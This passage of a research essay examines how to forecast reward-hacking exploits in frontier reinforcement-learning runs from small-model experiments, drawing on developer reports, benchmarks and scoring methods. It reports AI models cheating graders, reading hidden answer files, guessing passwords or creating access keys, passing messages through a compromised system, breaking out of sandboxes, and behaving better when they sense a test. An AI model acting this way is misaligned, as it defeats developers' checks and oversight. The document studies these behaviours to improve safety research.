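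The checkpoint also affects how much the repeats vary. In *WinDOM*, the three runs from one checkpoint differed by less than the gap between the best starting point and the alternatives. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning from very early checkpoints, with under 10 billion tokens of pretraining, could succeed or fail depending on the seed. The difference was not visible in training reward, but validation reward diverged midway. In a failed run, validation reward reached only 10%, which the model received for formatting. Repeats from an unfinished checkpoint could therefore overstate how much the final run would vary.

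Branching late saves compute within a single stage. Five branches from a point 80% of the way through a run together use as much compute as one full run. But training is usually most sensitive near its start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks after slightly changing one network in each pair. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions, but changing one later was not. Pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, although this varied by task, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

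Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured how the timing of a rounding change affected the final predictions of a mixture-of-experts model with 25 million parameters. The change came from splitting the work differently between processors, which altered nothing but the rounding. When the split differed from the start, the final predictions differed about 80% as much as with a new seed. When it changed 10% of the way through training, they differed 35% as much, and when it changed at 84%, only 2% as much. A branch with new data as well as new rounding would presumably differ more. Xin tested only two branching points and did not study reinforcement learning.

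A single branching point may also be unrepresentative. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made tiny changes at ten checkpoints of a small model. The next update changed by almost its full size at one checkpoint and by less than 4% at another.

For exploits, the developer has to branch the run before the outcome is settled. In recipe B from the first section, half the runs adopt an exploit around step 300 and the rest never do. Five branches from step 800 would almost certainly all have the same outcome as the original run, so the developer would learn nothing new about the exploit-run share. In recipe C, where onset comes at step 900, branches from step 800 could show how the outcome varies, provided that nothing earlier had already settled it. A developer who doesn't know when onset occurs can't use one set of branches to distinguish these cases.

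Reinitialising a model's top layers and retraining it creates new variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues used this method because repeatedly training large models from scratch would have cost too much, but they had too little retraining data to restore all of the original model's ability. In a study of exploits, this loss could change both the propensity to exploit and the honest success rate, so the share of runs that exploit would be measured on a weaker model than the one the developer plans to train.

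## What frontier models and their training runs show

A developer can check some small-model forecasts against a single frontier run if it recorded which exploits appeared, how often and when. Developers have begun to publish parts of such records, and outside researchers have measured exploits in many finished models. Exploits clearly occur in frontier models, but most of the published figures are exploit rates for individual models. Developers also repair their training environments (the tasks, tools and graders) during and between runs, so few runs end with the same training setup they started with.

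### Exploits inside frontier training runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some of the most detailed figures. Anthropic used another Claude model to screen rollouts from every step of reinforcement learning for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward in about 0.06% of rollouts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of rollouts for every model on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of the earlier models.

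Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of attempts, near 20%. If its figures for attempts and rewarded exploits applied to the same environments, only about one attempt in 300 earned a reward. A forecast that was right about attempts could therefore be wrong about rewarded exploits by a factor of hundreds.

The rates stayed roughly stable throughout training, so the run as a whole had no onset of the kind that small-model studies measure. A single environment could still have had one, because if an exploit spread to every rollout in one of 2,000 equally common environments, the overall rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

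The overall rate also isn't enough to work out the exposure of any one exploit. With the 256 rollouts per step that Lyu and colleagues used, a rate of 0.06% would mean 0.15 rewarded exploits per step, far below the lowest exposure at which an exploit won in their experiments. With 100,000 rollouts per step, the same rate would mean 60, but those could be divided among many different exploits, each too rare to spread.

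The choice of environments can affect the rate more than the choice of model. Anthropic also screened for rollouts in which a model used or looked for credentials it should not have. On a fixed set of older environments, the rate was below 0.01% for every model and zero for Mythos 5.1. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%.

Some computer-use environments had rewarded this behaviour by mistake. Their tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so it could get further by guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half encouraged hacking or made it possible, and withdrew those from future runs until it could improve them.

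Anthropic had tested new environments for exploits before training, but the older, less capable models it used could not find some of the hacks, so the tests failed to predict what a frontier run would find. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these hacks when they get much more compute per attempt, along with suitable prompts and software. A small model may therefore be able to find an exploit that never appears in its ordinary samples. But a heavily assisted search shows only that the exploit exists, and a forecast also needs an estimate of how often the larger model will produce it unaided.

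Reasoning about the grader may not be a useful early warning of reward exploits. OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason this way without special prompting. From the start of Mythos 5.1's training, most of the long coding rollouts contained such reasoning, and its frequency hardly rose. Anthropic thinks that most of these rollouts didn't go on to exploit the grader.

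### Repairs that change the recipe

Developers usually intervene before an exploit develops fully. OpenAI patched the two exploits that Baker and colleagues describe, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports larger interventions. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and was adding more and more disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

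The rollback resembles the branched runs in the previous section because two stretches of training started from the same checkpoint, but the second stretch used altered environments, so it was not a replicate. If Anthropic had also repeated the three days with the original environments and a new seed, it could have learned whether the same habits came back.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after repairs. It still missed some problems, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

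Records of exploits in smaller runs also end early because researchers fix the exploits. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter agents on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, in which an agent adds features to existing software. In one early run, agents recovered the reference code from places such as build folders, package archives and caches. They did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones, which implies that at most 29% of rollouts earned any reward. The tasks were hard, and in an initial screening a similar-sized model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. The researchers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files, so nobody knows how far the exploit would have spread.

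Models can find a new exploit after developers block an old one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that tried other commands after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions. It also describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software management system for over two months. OpenAI revoked their administrator access and patched the flaws, but days later the models found a new way to pass messages through the same system. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues patched a judge, another exploit soon took over. A forecast that names the first exploit may therefore be useless after the first repair, though a forecast that some exploit will spread could still be right.

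An Anthropic experiment suggests what might happen without such repairs. The company trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments that monitoring or review had shown to be hackable. The trained model strongly pursued high scores, and in simulated tests it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The model misbehaved less before this training. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about exploits and then trained it in vulnerable coding environments, where it learned to hack. Both experiments show that large models can learn exploits from real training environments, but not how often this happens in an ordinary run, because the researchers set up the training to make hacking likely.

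### Exploit rates in finished models

Reward hacking rates in tests of finished models range from zero to nearly 100%. Rogero reproduces an early result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In June 2025, METR reported reward hacking in 80% of attempts with a task's original prompt, 70% when the prompt included an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% when it included an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

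In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found much lower rates in 13 models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each task took several steps and had both an honest solution and shortcuts. In one task, models had to search a large log file for certain records, but OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them. Thaman counts this as an exploit even though the answers were correct. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. If each task or chain counts as one trial, a model that cheated in none of the 75 could still have a true rate of up to 4%, at 95% confidence.

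The exploit rate also depends on how well the environment is protected. Simple measures, such as removing access to the answer file, cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games so that software could reliably detect when a model used one. Hack rates for 12 models, averaged over four kinds of exploit, ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The table gives the rates for five of these models.

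| Model | Reads a hidden solution | Uses a bug in the game | Reads the opponent's instructions | Edits the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

The ranking of the models depends on the exploit. o3 hacked more than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first two columns and less in the last two, so a single score for a model's tendency to hack would poorly predict a particular exploit. The closest comparison of sizes within one family is between GPT-5.4 and its mini version. Their largest difference, 28% against 40% (7 and 10 hacks in 25 trials each), could easily be chance.

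### Harder and longer tasks

Difficulty has a more consistent effect. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, and tested five models. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. Each model had the same weights at every difficulty level, so differences in training can't explain the rise. Thaman found that models that almost never exploited standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

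In small training runs, exploits also spread mainly on hard problems, because honest attempts at those problems rarely earned reward and so were rarely reinforced instead. That mechanism can't directly affect finished models, which are no longer learning. These models may have learned during training to use exploits when a task is hard, or they may try to solve the task honestly first and use the exploit only when that fails.

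Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to find an exploit. If it had a constant 1% chance of finding and using one at each action, it would do so in about 10% of ten-action tasks and 63% of hundred-action tasks. The chance probably isn't constant, though. When Roth and colleagues let models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the exploit but almost always reused it afterward.

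*SpecBench* measures how reward hacking varies with the length of software projects, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. It measures hacking as the gap between a program's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Instead of writing a real compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up the visible tests' inputs in a table.

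The trend is loose, with an R² of 0.21, and part of it may not reflect hacking, since ordinary bugs also widen the gap. The visible tests check features one at a time while the hidden tests combine them, and features that work separately become more likely to fail together as a program grows.

### Why the rates don't form a size trend

*EvalSafetyGap* cites a gap between DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (13.9%) from Thaman's benchmark. Size can't explain the gap, because both models have 671 billion parameters. They also share the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. Thaman cautions that reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because all of their later training differs.

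Comparisons by capability disagree as well. According to Rogero, one report found that more capable models generally hack more, except among GPT models, and a benchmark found the same except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found the opposite. Developers don't usually publish the sizes of their leading models, so these studies can't plot hack rates against parameter count.

Newer models also benefit from what developers learned from older ones. Rewarded cheating fell from 0.12–0.44% to 0.06% across Claude models after Anthropic overhauled its environments and review process. Anthropic warns that differences between its models may partly reflect their different training mixes. A trend fitted to these rates would combine the effects of capability, environments and countermeasures, and extrapolating it would assume that all three keep changing together.

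Developers also replace tasks that models have mastered. Zhang and colleagues dropped 2,856 of the 5,370 tasks in one set because the model had solved each one in all eight attempts. Replacing tasks can hide a real change in hacking. Suppose that models exploit 2% of the tasks they can solve and 20% of those they can't. A model that can solve 70% of its tasks has an exploit rate of 7.4%, and a stronger model that can solve 90% of the same tasks has a rate of 3.8%. If the developer then swaps in harder tasks until the stronger model can solve only 70%, its exploit rate in training rises to 7.4%, the same as the weaker model's, even though its rate on the original tasks is about half as high.

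Tests of finished models can also mislead, because some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Telling Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, the same thing cut its rate only from 57% to 53%. Comparing the two versions only after telling them this would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement.

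In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested also appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. A low rate of misbehaviour in an audit is therefore weak evidence about what the same model did during training.

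Even a clean trend across past models might not continue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that a model's propensities could change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment.

### Records needed to score a forecast

To make a small-model forecast testable, a developer would have to record its exact terms, including the detector, before the large run starts. It would also have to save the version of each environment and run the small models on the same versions. Otherwise the forecast could be wrong because an environment changed after the small runs, rather than because of model size.

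The developer should also publish the large model's propensity for each known exploit and its rate of honest success at the start of the run, which would help separate errors about the starting model from errors about how training changes it. During the run, the developer would need to count all rollouts, attempted exploits, rewarded exploits and honest solutions for each environment and step. An average over the whole run, such as Anthropic's 0.06%, can't show when an exploit began in one environment.

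The detector's errors matter when exploits are this rare. If the true rate is 0.06% and the detector flags one in 1,000 clean rollouts, the measured rate will be about 0.16%. Missed exploits are even harder to measure. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits, but that result is compatible with exploits in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs. A developer would have to check far larger samples and publish how often the detector flagged clean runs and how often it missed exploits.

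A complete log of patches, rollbacks and restarts is just as important, because it makes an interrupted run partly usable. Let $F(t)$ be the forecast probability that onset comes by step $t$, and $f(t)$ the probability that it comes at exactly step $t$. A standard way to score the forecast is

$$
\text{score}=
\begin{cases}
\log f(t) & \text{if onset comes at step } t,\\
\log\big(1-F(s)\big) & \text{if staff intervene at step } s \text{ before onset.}
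\end{cases}
$$

Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of onset by step 200 and another gave 5%. If staff change the environment at step 200 and onset hasn't occurred, the second forecaster gave that outcome 1.9 times the probability the first did (0.95 against 0.5). This comparison is valid only if the intervention had nothing to do with the exploit. If staff intervened because they saw the exploit spreading, scoring the run as clean would unfairly reward the second forecaster. A low onset threshold, such as 1% of rollouts in an environment, reduces this problem because onset will usually come before anyone reacts. The developer could also copy the checkpoint just before a patch and train the copy a while longer without it, to see what would have happened under the original recipe.

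A developer can test many forecasts in one frontier run by making a separate forecast for each environment. The outcomes aren't independent, because all the environments train the same model and a behavior learned in one can spread to others. If outcomes in 500 environments had a pairwise correlation of 0.05, they would carry about as much information as 19 independent outcomes. That would still be far more than a single yes-or-no result for the whole run, and enough to begin checking whether the forecast probabilities match how often exploits appear.
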